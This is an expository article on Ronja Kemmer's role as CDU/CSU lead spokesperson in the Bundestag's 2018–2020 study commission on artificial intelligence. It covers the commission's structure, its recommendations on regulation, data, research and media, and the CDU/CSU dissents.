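# Ronja Kemmer, the CDU/CSU and the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

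## The study commission and Kemmer's role in it

Ronja Kemmer is a German economist and politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from December 2014 to May 2026. From September 2018 to October 2020 she was lead spokesperson (Obfrau) of the CDU/CSU group on a commission that examined artificial intelligence (AI) for the Bundestag. The CDU/CSU group is the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), and it then governed in coalition with the Social Democratic Party (SPD). The commission's final report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Drucksache (printed paper) 19/23700. Its roughly 800 pages cover subjects as varied as competition law, nursing care, rail transport and deep fakes.

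### What a study commission can decide

A study commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a temporary Bundestag body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a broad subject and recommend action to lawmakers. It cannot pass laws, spend money or instruct ministers, and its recommendations are not binding. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the commission, said in an account of its first public results that the recommendations were addressed to the Bundestag, the federal government, the federal states and the European Union. Some of them were outside the Bundestag's powers. For example, Steier lists compulsory computer science at school, but the states set school curricula.

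Paragraph 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure requires parliament to set up a study commission if a quarter of its members ask for one. The parliamentary groups agree on the members, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, they nominate members in proportion to their size. The commission must report early enough for the Bundestag to debate the result before the parliamentary term ends. The rules also say that a commission should have no more than nine outside experts, but this one had 19, along with 19 members of parliament.

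Each parliamentary group picked its own experts for the commission. The SPD's group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), for example, introduced its experts in the press release *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018), two weeks before the first meeting. The experts sat on the commission as members in their own right and could sign dissents. The Bundestag's membership lists enter them under the group that nominated them, which shows which side each expert sat on but does not make them party members.

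### How the coalition set it up

In May 2018 the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the CSU's members within the joint CDU/CSU group, published a paper in which the coalition's CDU/CSU and SPD groups announced a motion for a study commission on AI. The paper described AI as a driver of innovation in mobility, security and health, and as a decisive factor in competition between companies. It called for Germany to take the lead in innovation and become an international pioneer. The commission was to examine AI's opportunities, potential and challenges.

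According to the English summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020), the Bundestag established the commission on 26 June 2018. A press release from the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion dates the decision to 28 June; the earlier date is probably that of the motion and the later one that of the vote. Two opposition groups, the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) and the left-wing Die Linke, joined the coalition in the decision. The other two, the Greens and the right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD), did not, but both took seats on the commission. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018).

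The commission was to examine AI and its effects on society, the economy and the environment, and to jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers. Its members deliberately described AI rather than defining it, and put learning systems at the centre of the description. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members on the SPD side, compiled extracts from the final report for trade unionists. In one extract, the commission judged that no existing system came near human abilities and that none was likely to in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on systems already in use or realistic within a few years.

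### Six project groups and a general report

The subject was too broad for one body to work through in sequence, so the commission split into six project groups, each with its own field and its own part of the final report. The groups on business, government and health worked first. Kemmer chaired the business group, which met from February to September 2019. Three more groups followed in a second phase, one on work, education and research, one on mobility, and one on media.

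Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one project group. The table lists the chairs and the CDU/CSU side as of 12 June 2020, without deputies, based on the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020).

| Project group | Chair | CDU/CSU members of parliament | Experts on the CDU/CSU side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Business | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer, Jan Metzler | Wolfgang Ecker, Tina Klüwer |
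| 2 Government | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | Christoph Bernstiel, Stefan Sauer | Alexander Filipović, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, Sebastian Wieczorek |
| 3 Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Claudia Schmidtke, Tino Sorge, Andreas Steier | Susanne Dehmel, Antonio Krüger |
| 4 Work, education, research | René Röspel (SPD) | Marc Biadacz, Jana Schimke, Andreas Steier | Susanne Dehmel, Antonio Krüger |
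| 5 Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Jan Metzler, Stefan Sauer, Felix Schreiner | Wolfgang Ecker, Sebastian Wieczorek |
| 6 Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Hansjörg Durz, Ronja Kemmer | Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer, Jörg Müller-Lietzkow |

The summary of the business project group's provisional results, which the Bundestag issued in December 2019, shows how the group got from disagreement to a text. At first, some members saw AI mainly as a source of productivity and a better life, while others thought it could worsen existing problems of social justice and employment. They also disagreed on whether an AI system is an "empty shell" without values of its own. Both sides could cite studies. So the group first agreed on a stocktake and a common goal for 2030, and sketched scenarios for start-ups, medium-sized firms and large corporations. It then analysed strengths and weaknesses sector by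 sector and based its recommendations on that analysis. It left questions that cut across all fields, such as data and law, to the full commission.

The draft then went to the full commission. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (agenda) for the 14th meeting gives an idea of a working day. The two spokeswomen of the Data Ethics Commission, a separate advisory body, presented their results in a twenty-minute public slot, and questions followed in closed session. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU and Falko Mohrs of the SPD, both members of Kemmer's project group, reported from a commission on competition law. The members then turned to a project group's draft report.

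The members picked out the questions common to all fields from these discussions and dealt with them in the general report (Mantelbericht), which covered data, discrimination and risk, law, ethics, society, sustainability, research and, as a late addition, pandemics. Covid-19 had by then also changed how the commission worked. The project groups moved to video conferences, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. The commission dropped its planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. The project group on work, education and research also thought time was short. It had met from October 2019 to June 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020). Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups.

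The commission published a summary after each phase and opened an online platform for comments in spring 2020. On 28 September 2020 it presented its findings in a two-and-a-half-hour livestream. The programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists only experts on the three panels, four of the nine from the CDU/CSU side. The politicians spoke last, in two fifteen-minute rounds with three parliamentary groups in each. Kemmer summed up for the CDU/CSU. The commission handed the final report to Schäuble on 28 October.

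### Majority text, dissent and reply

The brief's word "jointly" did not require unanimity. According to a note on the first page of the business group's summary, the text reflects the position of the group's majority, and members will enter their dissents only in the final report. Until then, a minority could record its views only in footnotes. In one footnote, some members argue that only AI that serves the common good deserves public support, not AI as such. In another, the SPD and the Greens reject the idea that protecting personal data is an obstacle in Germany and Europe.

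Members on the losing side had more space in the final report to state their objections. Those who rejected or wished to qualify a passage wrote a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum), named the chapter it addressed and signed it individually. The report printed these opinions but kept the passages as the majority had adopted them. Other members could answer a dissent with a reply (Replik). Schröder and Röspel count 71 dissents and six replies.

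The distribution of seats explains why a governing party might need this instrument. In every project group the CDU/CSU side had five of the thirteen full seats and the SPD side three, so the coalition had a majority of eight if both voted together. Without the SPD, the CDU/CSU needed at least two opposition votes, and if the SPD voted with the opposition, the CDU/CSU lost eight to five. The coalition parties split over data. In the business group the SPD had to put its objection in a footnote, and the CDU/CSU members dissented from the general report's recommendations on AI and law.

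A dissent in the final report is good evidence of what its signatories thought, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of a party's position. The CDU/CSU members may have let a passage stand because they agreed with it, because it was part of a bargain or because they thought the point was not worth contesting.

### Negotiating as a governing party

The CDU/CSU could also shape AI policy outside the commission. The federal government had its own AI strategy, with 3 billion euros planned up to 2025, and was updating it while the commission worked. Some members of parliament worried that the government would get ahead of the commission. In a question whose answer the Bundestag (2020) printed in April 2020, they demanded that the government act on the commission's recommendations without delay and warned against faits accomplis that might run counter to the common good.

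The coalition partners were also negotiating outside the study commission. In September 2020, weeks before the final report came out, the CDU/CSU and SPD groups tabled a joint motion (Drucksache 19/22181) on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, a consultation paper in preparation for EU legislation. They could agree on a motion and still disagree in the study commission, where a split did not endanger the government. A concession by the CDU/CSU in the final report created no legal duty, but it gave the SPD and the opposition a text to quote whenever the government did something else.

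Schröder, one of the SPD's experts, tried to measure how much the other side got. He had sat on the national executive of the services union ver.di until September 2019. After publication he checked the final report against 21 trade union demands and found agreement on 15, partial agreement on four and none on two, which were state-funded part-time work for training and protection for whistleblowers. The scoring is his own, and several of the demands, such as that AI should make work easier, are so general that hardly anyone would oppose them. Even so, the amount of agreement he found shows that the report did not simply set out CDU/CSU positions.

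### Kemmer and her group

Kemmer was an economist with almost four years in parliament when she joined the commission. According to her published CV, she took a bachelor's degree in economics and business administration at Tübingen and Lund and a double master's in economics at Hohenheim and Pavia. She finished the master's in November 2015, eleven months after entering the Bundestag. Before entering parliament, she had worked for a member of a state parliament.

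Each parliamentary group has one lead spokesperson on a committee or commission, who speaks and negotiates for the group. She settles agendas, guests and timetables with the chair and the other groups' spokespersons, presents her group's demands when the wording is negotiated, and finds out which compromises its members and experts will accept. She has no veto or extra vote. The chair, in this case Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, runs the meetings. Kemmer's counterpart in the SPD was René Röspel, who, like her, also chaired a project group.

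She was therefore the CDU/CSU's lead spokesperson on the commission as a whole, chair of the business group and an ordinary member of the media group. As chair, she had to produce a text that a majority would support, and as lead spokesperson she had to say where the CDU/CSU disagreed with the majority. A photograph of the final report's handover, in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), shows her beside Kolbe and the same five politicians who had summed up for the other groups in September. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, the digital industry's association, was also there.

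Dehmel was one of six experts who signed the CDU/CSU dissent on data, together with Ecker, Filipović, Krüger, Müller-Lietzkow and Wieczorek. The eight members of parliament who signed were Biadacz, Durz, Kemmer, Metzler, Sauer, Schmidtke, Steier and Nadine Schön, who had no seat in any of the project groups in June 2020. In its summary, the Bundestag attributes the dissent to the CDU/CSU parliamentary group, although nearly half of the signatories were outside experts. Tina Klüwer, the seventh expert on the CDU/CSU side, had sat with Kemmer in both of her project groups but is not among the signatories.

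## What the report recommended on regulation, trustworthy AI and research

The commission did not expect systems with human abilities any time soon, so its recommendations concern learning systems that were in use or close to being used in 2020.

In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel compiled, the commission describes a learning system as one for which humans set only the starting configuration. The system then trains on data and keeps adjusting how it works, often in ways that people find hard to follow. This makes regulation difficult, because a system that changes after its approval may no longer be the one an inspector tested, and a decision that nobody can trace is hard to challenge.

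### Duties for high-risk uses

The commission believed that many existing laws already applied to developers and users of AI. For example, an employer who sorts job applications with AI must comply with German anti-discrimination law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and must respect the rights of the works council. A manufacturer of diagnostic software must follow the EU's rules on medical devices.

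The commission recommended special duties only for high-risk applications, to avoid treating all AI systems as suspect. Transparency requirements should depend on how critical a system is in its particular use. A system that decides on social benefits, where a mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent, would have to meet stricter requirements than one that recommends films, even if both used similar methods.

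The commission wanted supervision to stay mainly with the authorities that already know their sector. According to the Bundestag's summary, lawmakers should review the existing rules for each sector and add requirements where a specific use of AI creates additional risks. The commission also wanted Germany to press for a single EU-wide strategy on AI risks, building on the European Commission's White Paper, and named certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as possible instruments.

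A few weeks earlier, the CDU/CSU and SPD groups had taken up the same questions in *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), their joint Bundestag motion on the White Paper. They were sceptical of a central European authority for AI and preferred closer cooperation between existing ones. They wrote that certification could set European products apart from Chinese and American ones, but would slow innovation if the rules were too detailed. They considered AI products difficult to certify and wanted to certify processes as well.

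The commission and the coalition differed more on liability. The commission thought existing law was basically adequate for compensating people for damage caused by AI systems, and saw no urgent need for new provisions. It asked only that AI standards make a system's internal processes traceable, so that the parties can prove what happened. In their motion, the coalition groups, including the CDU/CSU, also saw no reason to rewrite liability law as a whole, but they wanted operators of high-risk systems to be strictly liable for any damage these cause to others, as keepers of vehicles and animals already are under German law. They also wanted to adapt the rule that ties a product's safety to the moment it comes onto the market, since updates and learning can change an AI system afterwards.

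### The dispute over risk classes

A risk-class system groups AI systems in advance by the harm they could do and sets stricter duties for the higher classes. The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body the federal government had appointed, proposed five such levels in its opinion of October 2019. Systems on the first level, with little or no potential for harm, would need no special rules. On the second level, operators would face transparency duties and checks after the fact. The third level would add approval before use, and the fourth would add continuous oversight by the authorities through a live interface. Lawmakers would ban systems on the fifth level, wholly or in part.

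According to the Bundestag's summary, the study commission disagreed about the "general and ex ante" sorting of AI systems into risk classes. Someone has to decide which applications are high-risk before special duties can apply to them. The members seem to have disagreed over whether to decide this in advance for whole types of system or case by case for each use.

In their Bundestag motion, the coalition groups doubted advance classification for several reasons. The same application can carry different risks depending on how someone uses it, even within one sector. It is hard to predict or control what data a learning system will receive in operation, so malfunctions may appear only after the test phase. The groups also thought a risk assessment should reflect the likelihood of harm as well as its severity.

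The argument for risk classes is that authorities can act before anyone is harmed and companies know early which duties they will face. In a later white paper, Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, described the aim as making systems safer and more trustworthy without over-regulation, by applying tailored rules to selected systems before use. The point about malfunctions after testing counts only partly against the Data Ethics Commission's proposal, because its fourth level provides for continuous oversight, which is meant to catch such malfunctions.

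Parts of the idea had support in the study commission. According to the Bundestag's summary of its provisional results, the project group on work, education and research suggested a similar scale for workplaces, provided that it also measured how a system benefited the various groups in a company. Kemmer's own project group, on business, thought an international classification of AI products, similar to the energy labels on electrical appliances, could help consumers. Such a label would not by itself impose duties on anyone. Schröder listed the unions' demand for a binding check for dangers before any use of AI among those the commission had fully met. That reading is generous, because the report reserves special duties for high-risk applications.

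The best contemporary evidence of the CDU/CSU's position is the motion it wrote jointly with the SPD. The two groups reject a one-size-fits-all solution and call for rules that depend on the sector and the use. They also ask for a review of whether the EU's proposed division into high and low risk is sufficient, taking the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations into account. This looks like a compromise, but the motion doesn't show which group wanted what.

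The CDU/CSU stated its position more clearly in November 2023, when it was in opposition and the Bundestag's digital committee was discussing a Die Linke motion on the draft EU AI Act. It objected to putting an application in the same risk category whatever its context, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). That fits the 2020 motion, since the CDU/CSU accepted stricter rules for dangerous uses. The summary of the final report marks no CDU/CSU dissent on the regulation chapter.

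### Human-centred AI

The commission took human-centred AI as its model, meaning that AI applications should above all serve human well-being and dignity and benefit society. They should preserve, and if possible strengthen, people's freedom to decide and their control over how they live. The commission also expected people to accept AI if they trusted it, and thought the technology could not succeed commercially without that acceptance. It believed commercial success would in turn protect Europe from depending on AI based on other values.

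The parliamentary groups disagreed about whether the final report was likely to build trust in AI. The research committee discussed the report in November 2020, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021). The CDU/CSU praised its balance between responsibility and opportunity. The group cited a Bitkom survey in which the share of people who saw AI as an opportunity rose from 48 per cent in 2018 to 62 per cent two years later, and concluded that the commission had been part of the public debate. The survey figures do not show whether the commission contributed to the change. The FDP complained that the word "risk" appeared twice as often in the report as "opportunity".

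The commission's ethics chapter drew on a study that counted the principles in 84 documents on AI ethics. Transparency came first, with 73 mentions, followed by justice and fairness with 68. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 documents and dignity in only 13. The commission based its recommendations on these common principles but picked out eight principles as especially important. The table lists them with the commission's keywords.

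| Principle | What the commission includes |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Self-determination, freedom of decision, no manipulation |
| Being human | Interaction between humans and machines, how people see themselves |
| Trust | Confidence, optimism, criticism, cohesion |
| Common good | Promoting prosperity, benefits, interests |
| Responsibility | Doing good, the actors involved, cooperation |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, openness |
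| Justice | Participation, distribution, merit |
| Non-discrimination | Equal rights, fairness |

The eight keywords do not follow the count. They omit avoiding harm and protecting data, which appeared in 60 and 47 of the documents, and include "being human", which is not a category in the count. The keywords are broad enough for almost any party to accept. "Justice", for instance, covers both distribution and merit, on which the parties have long disagreed.

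The commission proposed mostly non-binding ways to put the principles into practice. It suggested professional ethics for software developers, ethical questions in audits and certification, and a code for companies and authorities modelled on the one for good corporate governance. It also wanted the state to set an example.

The commission said citizens should be told when an AI system is in use, depending on how critical the context is. Anyone affected by a decision based on AI should receive enough information to exercise their rights and, if necessary, question the decision. The commission recommended simple labels, for example on chatbots, and explanations in plain language. Humans should continue to make personnel decisions, and employers should tell people what data the system uses, for what purpose and by what logic. Public bodies that use AI where equal treatment is especially important,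 such as access to social benefits, should regularly check both the system's result and the official's final decision for discrimination. The general duties to inform people appear in the summary's chapter on people and society. The CDU/CSU dissented from that chapter, but its dissent concerned media markets.

### When a public authority may automate a decision

In administrative law, transparency can determine whether an authority may use an AI system at all. In an argument that Schröder and Röspel include in their extracts, the commission first distinguishes decisions that the law fully determines from those that leave the authority some discretion.

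The commission concluded that, as the law stood in 2020, an authority could fully automate a decision only if the law fully determined the outcome and a statute expressly allowed automation. German law has three provisions on fully automated decisions, covering taxes, social benefits and general administration. Suppose a statute grants a fixed allowance to every parent of a child under three. The law fully determines the outcome because the office has no discretion and must pay any family that meets the conditions. A court can check those conditions without knowing how the software worked.

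If the office may waive a repayment in cases of hardship, two officials could lawfully reach different results on the same facts. The family can still go to court, because Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees judicial review of state action. But the judges can review the use of discretion only if they know which considerations led to the decision. These can be traced in older expert systems with fixed rules. They could not be traced, at least so far, in neural networks and other learning systems, so the commission ruled those systems out for discretionary decisions as long as they remained black boxes.

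AI may more commonly only advise an official, and no statute covered that case. The commission reasoned that if officials typically follow the AI's recommendation, the recommendation itself may burden the citizen and so require a legal basis. Whether parliament has to legislate would then depend on how officials behave, which nobody had studied enough. The commission called for research into whether administrative staff ever contradict such recommendations in their daily work.

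According to a paper that the Bundestag printed in the current term, a commission on the welfare state recently proposed using AI in discretionary decisions. The paper contains the same warning that it may be impossible to trace how AI systems reach their results.

### Autonomous weapons

The commission called for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It wanted the federal government to keep working towards one internationally, in a way that would let as many states as possible take part. The recommendation did not commit Germany to a ban of its own. The wish for broad participation suggests that the commission preferred a slower agreement with many states to a quick one among those already convinced. Schröder counted the union demand for a ban as fully met. The Bundestag's summary lists security and defence among the topics for AI research, so the commission did not object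 to military AI in general.

### Research, funding and the AI campus

The commission thought German AI research was good and had an outstanding international reputation in many fields. The project group on work, education and research singled out AI in physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, where Germany had been world-class for decades. It also found strong and varied work on language, machine learning and computer vision. In cutting-edge research, however, Germany had a lot of catching up to do on pay and working conditions, and on attracting foreign researchers and keeping the researchers it had. Its leading institutions were not very visible abroad.

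Companies' use of AI also lagged behind research. In 2020 only 6 per cent of companies in Germany used AI, and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to, according to the Bundestag's summary of the project group's results. Kemmer's business group cited a study for the economics ministry in which 75 per cent of companies said AI was not relevant to them.

The commission wanted universities and research institutes to help narrow the gap by simplifying their procedures and adopting special rules for working with start-ups. It also wanted test spaces, or sandboxes, where researchers and companies can try out AI under real conditions within a legal framework designed for the purpose. The business group had called for these in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), and the health and mobility groups also took up the idea. The commission also proposed "moonshots", ambitious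 and socially beneficial projects that the market would not fund by itself.

The commission recommended that Germany and other European states invest "far more resources" in AI research. It wanted permanent places for basic research at universities, early support for promising new fields, and European centres built on broad networks of research and industry. The 3 billion euros in the government's own strategy come to roughly 430 million a year if spread evenly over 2019 to 2025. "Far more" implies an increase, but the summary gives no figure, so nobody could later hold the government to it.

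As a governing party, the CDU/CSU could endorse the commission's call for much more money without having to provide it. In its earlier motion with the SPD, however, it had asked the government to strengthen AI research by setting priorities "within the existing financial framework", and had tied further support to the available budget.

Other groups had doubts about the research chapter. The SPD supported more funding but told the research committee that a different pay system for academics would be hard to introduce. In a written dissent, the Greens had complained that the commission used a kind of task force for research, with unclear membership and no chance to invite outside experts, instead of the separate project group they had wanted. They said this had made a detailed analysis of Germany's strengths and weaknesses impossible. The government said it was not planning any transfer funds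 and would develop "application hubs" for fields such as health and self-driving cars.

The committee heard these comments on 18 November 2020, while discussing an AfD motion for a central AI campus modelled on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The AfD wanted the campus, preferably in southern or south-western Germany, to have funding tied to gross domestic product and a significant share of the 100 new AI professorships the government had planned. It argued that a single well-known site would attract top researchers and let scientists from different fields exchange ideas informally. For comparison, it cited a billion dollars for AI at MIT and two billion for an AI park in Beijing. The AfD said the government had chosen to spread its funding after consulting research institutions that were themselves spread out and naturally favoured this.

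The CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP, Die Linke and the Greens rejected the proposal in committee, and only the AfD voted for it. The CDU/CSU replied that the government's strategy had already established five competence centres, which Germany should now develop further at European level. According to the Bundestag's account of the meeting, it also said that Germany had many well-known institutions for basic research but was weak at turning results into innovations.

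This answered the claim that Germany lacked a plan, but not the AfD's argument about visibility, which the commission had also identified as a problem. The commission proposed European centres as a remedy. The government told the committee that it would connect existing expertise in France and Germany through a network open to others, as it did not want to build a new Franco-German centre.

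## The CDU/CSU dissents on data and on media markets

The final report contains 71 dissenting opinions, about one for every eleven pages. The Bundestag's summary groups selected recommendations into seven chapters and marks dissents on three of them. Die Linke objected to the chapter on business and work, and the CDU/CSU objected to the chapters on data and on people and society. The CDU/CSU still voted for the report. Hoffmann (2020) reported in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly *Jungle World*, that only Die Linke abstained.

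The same eight members of parliament signed both CDU/CSU dissents, but two of the experts signed only the one on data.

| | Dissent on data | Dissent on media markets |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter of the summary | 1, data | 6, people and society |
| Chapter of the full report | General report 5.7, recommendations on AI and law | Media project group 4.2.6, recommendations on media markets |
| Members of parliament | Biadacz, Durz, Kemmer, Metzler, Sauer, Schmidtke, Schön, Steier | The same eight |
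| Experts | Dehmel, Ecker, Filipović, Krüger, Müller-Lietzkow, Wieczorek | Dehmel, Ecker, Krüger, Wieczorek |

The summary lists the chapters and signatories but not the signatories' reasons, any reply to them or the total number of CDU/CSU dissents. The original lists of signatories are not alphabetical, so the first name on each may indicate who took the lead. Wieczorek's name comes first on the data dissent and Kemmer's on the media dissent.

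### Making more data available

Learning systems need data mainly for training, and the commission wanted companies, researchers and public bodies to be able to use more of the data that already existed. In an extract that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission says that a company with large data collections has an advantage in using AI, and that competitors with little data find it hard or even impossible to challenge that company because they cannot access its data. These competitors could pool their own data, but such plans often fail because the companies are unsure whether pooling would break competition law.

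Suppose several makers of packaging machines each have a few hundred records of breakdowns. None of them has enough to train a system that predicts faults, but together they might. However, they are competitors, and the records could reveal how many machines each has sold and to whom. The commission suggested trust centres, through which companies could share anonymised or non-personal data securely, and data cooperatives spanning several industries. It hoped these would curb the tendency towards monopoly in the data economy, where large international platforms had the advantage.

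The commission left open how far the state should go, naming both support for voluntary data sharing and rules on rights of access. A company that owns valuable data can refuse to join a voluntary scheme but may have to comply with a right of access.

The commission also wanted common standards so that AI systems could combine data from different sources, for instance along a supply chain or between public offices. It supported GAIA-X, a European initiative for a networked data infrastructure that the German government had launched, and wanted public bodies to use their purchasing power to reduce dependence on providers outside the EU. It also wanted to develop the widely varying laws on open data (data that anyone may use).

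The commission thought European data policy should stress fundamental rights and offer an alternative to a Chinese model that serves state control and a US model shaped by the interests of large platforms. Petra Sitte of Die Linke, whom Hoffmann quotes, objected that the report defined Europe's development only by its competition with those two countries.

The commission recommended letting people release their health data voluntarily and in stages, and withdraw it again. It wanted a national health care register, or a group of registers, and wanted data protection law in the health sector harmonised quickly on the basis of the GDPR. It also wanted data protection authorities to be closely involved. A right of withdrawal makes such a scheme easier to trust, but it is harder to honour once a developer has trained a system on the data, a case the summary does not address.

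### Keeping the GDPR and clarifying it

The commission believed that the GDPR balanced data protection and innovation, and wanted to preserve that balance. But it saw legal uncertainty about how some of the rules apply to AI. For example, a hospital that wants to train a diagnostic system on old X-rays has to judge whether it may use them for this new purpose and how thoroughly it must anonymise them. Two hospitals could reach different answers, and a cautious one might drop the project.

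The commission wanted to resolve part of this uncertainty through codes of conduct and certification, both of which the GDPR provides for. An industry could use a code to spell out how its members should apply the rules, and certification could confirm that a specific data processing method complies with them. The commission wanted these voluntary commitments evaluated after five years and, if necessary, replaced by law. The prospect of legislation gives an industry a reason to write a useful code, but a weak code could remain in place for those five years. The commission also wanted lawmakers to resolve problems identified in the official evaluation of the GDPR without changing the regulation's fundamental principles.

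The commission also recommended examining whether, and how far, it would make sense to punish intentional attempts to undo anonymisation, which were not a criminal offence in 2020. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so developers can use it much more freely. But somebody who has an anonymised list of taxi journeys and knows where one passenger lives may be able to work out which journeys that passenger took.

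This fits its expectation that greater trust in anonymisation would increase the supply of training data, because people and companies are more likely to release data if they believe nobody will trace it back to them. A broad offence could also deter researchers who try to break anonymisation to test it, so lawmakers would probably need to exempt them.

### The dissent on data and Bitkom's position

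In the summary's data chapter, only the part on data protection comes from chapter 5.7 of the general report. The recommendations on trust structures and GAIA-X come from the business project group, those on health data from the health group, and those on standards and open data from a different chapter of the general report. The dissent mentions none of these other chapters, so it was probably about data protection, but this does not show which proposals the signatories opposed or what they wanted instead.

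The CDU/CSU parliamentary group had set out its general view of data five months earlier, in a position paper of 26 May titled *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2020). The group described data as an indispensable basis for knowledge and decisions, and as especially valuable because people can reuse and improve it without limit. It placed German data policy in a "contest of systems" with countries such as China.

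Unlimited reuse of a machine tool's readings raises few data protection problems, but unlimited reuse of personal data conflicts with two principles of the GDPR. Purpose limitation generally ties the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected, and data minimisation limits the data to what that purpose requires. Still, the CDU/CSU members were not necessarily hostile to data protection. Andreas Steier, who signed both dissents, called it an enormously important precondition when he spoke about AI in health care.

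Bitkom, the digital industry's association, took a clearer position on data minimisation. On the day the commission handed over its report, Bitkom (2020) praised it as a reference work of lasting value. But Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, demanded that data availability and data sovereignty replace data minimisation as the guiding idea, arguing that data was far too valuable to leave unused for good. Data sovereignty usually means that people and companies control what happens to their data.

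The commission also wanted more data, but proposed to get it through anonymisation, voluntary release and shared infrastructure, without changing the GDPR's principles. Bitkom wanted to change one of those principles, or at least the thinking behind it. Berg spoke of a guiding idea and did not propose amending any particular article. The commission and Bitkom were closer on AI regulation, since both wanted to build on existing rules and authorities in each sector.

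Clarifying the law through a code of conduct could have helped companies that were already allowed to use the data but were unsure of it. If the law clearly forbade the use, only new legislation could have given companies what they wanted.

Bitkom's later survey, *Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026), offers some support for the commission's approach. Companies generally supported the aims of data protection but found it costly and complex in practice. This suggests that implementation is a large part of the problem, although even a clear rule can be expensive to follow.

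Bitkom was less keen on making companies' own data available. In its response to another commission's final report, it said that access to data should rest on freedom of contract and therefore be voluntary, and that existing laws were sufficient. It accepted rules on access only in very limited cases. Berg warned that international competitors would be delighted if German companies handed them their data. The association thus favoured voluntary sharing over rights of access, the two routes that the study commission had named.

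Susanne Dehmel, who signed both dissents, was the member of Bitkom's management responsible for law and security. She was a direct link between the association and the CDU/CSU side of the commission. But she was one of fourteen signatories of the data dissent, and her signature does not prove that the others shared the association's view of data minimisation.

### Platforms and the digital tax

The media project group also linked control of data to market power. According to the Bundestag's 7 September 2020 summary of the group's provisional results, internet services only seem free, because users give their data in exchange. Few users clearly understand how platforms collect and analyse this data. The platforms sell the combined data for advertising and use it to select posts that AI systems predict will hold a user's attention.

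Print newspapers also earn part of their income from advertising, but they don't have as much data on their readers' behaviour or AI systems of their own to exploit it. The group concluded that recommendation systems strengthen platforms in the media markets even if the platforms produce no content themselves. To preserve media diversity, the group thought it sensible to adapt competition law and, "if appropriate", to introduce a digital tax.

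The summary of the final report is firmer on the tax. It calls a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies a useful instrument for preserving media diversity, because these services give the companies a disproportionate share of the advertising markets. The summary is more cautious than the September text on competition law. It mentions only applying the law, whereas the group had wanted to adapt it.

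The commission had limited evidence of how much of the platforms' power came from AI. Hoffmann quotes a passage in the report that says nobody could yet trace economic effects in the media precisely to AI or capture them in statistics, but that AI was obviously increasing concentration significantly in parts of the market. Both statements can be true, but they make it difficult to say how large a tax the problem would justify.

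It is also unclear how the tax would protect media diversity. The government could spend the revenue on independent journalism, or the tax could weaken the platforms' advantage by making their advertising less profitable. But the platforms might pass the cost on to advertisers and keep their market share. Hoffmann pointed out that the proposal left the design of the tax open. Lawmakers would have had to decide which companies to tax and how much of their income came from AI-based services, which is hard to determine when AI selects both the posts and the advertisements on the same page.

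### Political advertising and upload filters

Political microtargeting means collecting information about people, predicting how they will react and choosing which political advertisements to show them on that basis. The commission wanted the law to limit the use of behavioural data for this purpose, in place of the voluntary measures some platforms had taken. The limits were to apply both to how advertisers chose their audiences and to the platforms' own systems that display advertisements.

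The second part covers targeting by the platform itself, which would otherwise be left out. If a party asked a platform to show an advertisement to everyone under 40 in Stuttgart, without using any data on behaviour, the platform's AI could still show it mainly to those whose past clicks suggest that they will respond.

The media group considered research into how microtargeting affects voting more urgent than any rule. It also recommended a legal limit before anyone had established how strongly the practice influences elections. Evidence was lacking partly because researchers could not get the necessary data from the platforms, and the group wanted the dominant platforms to provide it through technical interfaces.

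The group said that upload filters, which check posts automatically before they appear, could already recognise a film or a song very well, even if someone had mirrored the picture or added noise. But they could not reliably determine whether an upload infringed copyright, because that may depend on the context or on a licence that the software has no access to. Hate speech filters were similarly unreliable with irony, parody and quotations.

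Platforms were nevertheless under pressure to use such filters. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires them to act against unlicensed uploads, and German law required large social networks to remove or block presumably illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Platforms received far too many uploads for people to check them all.

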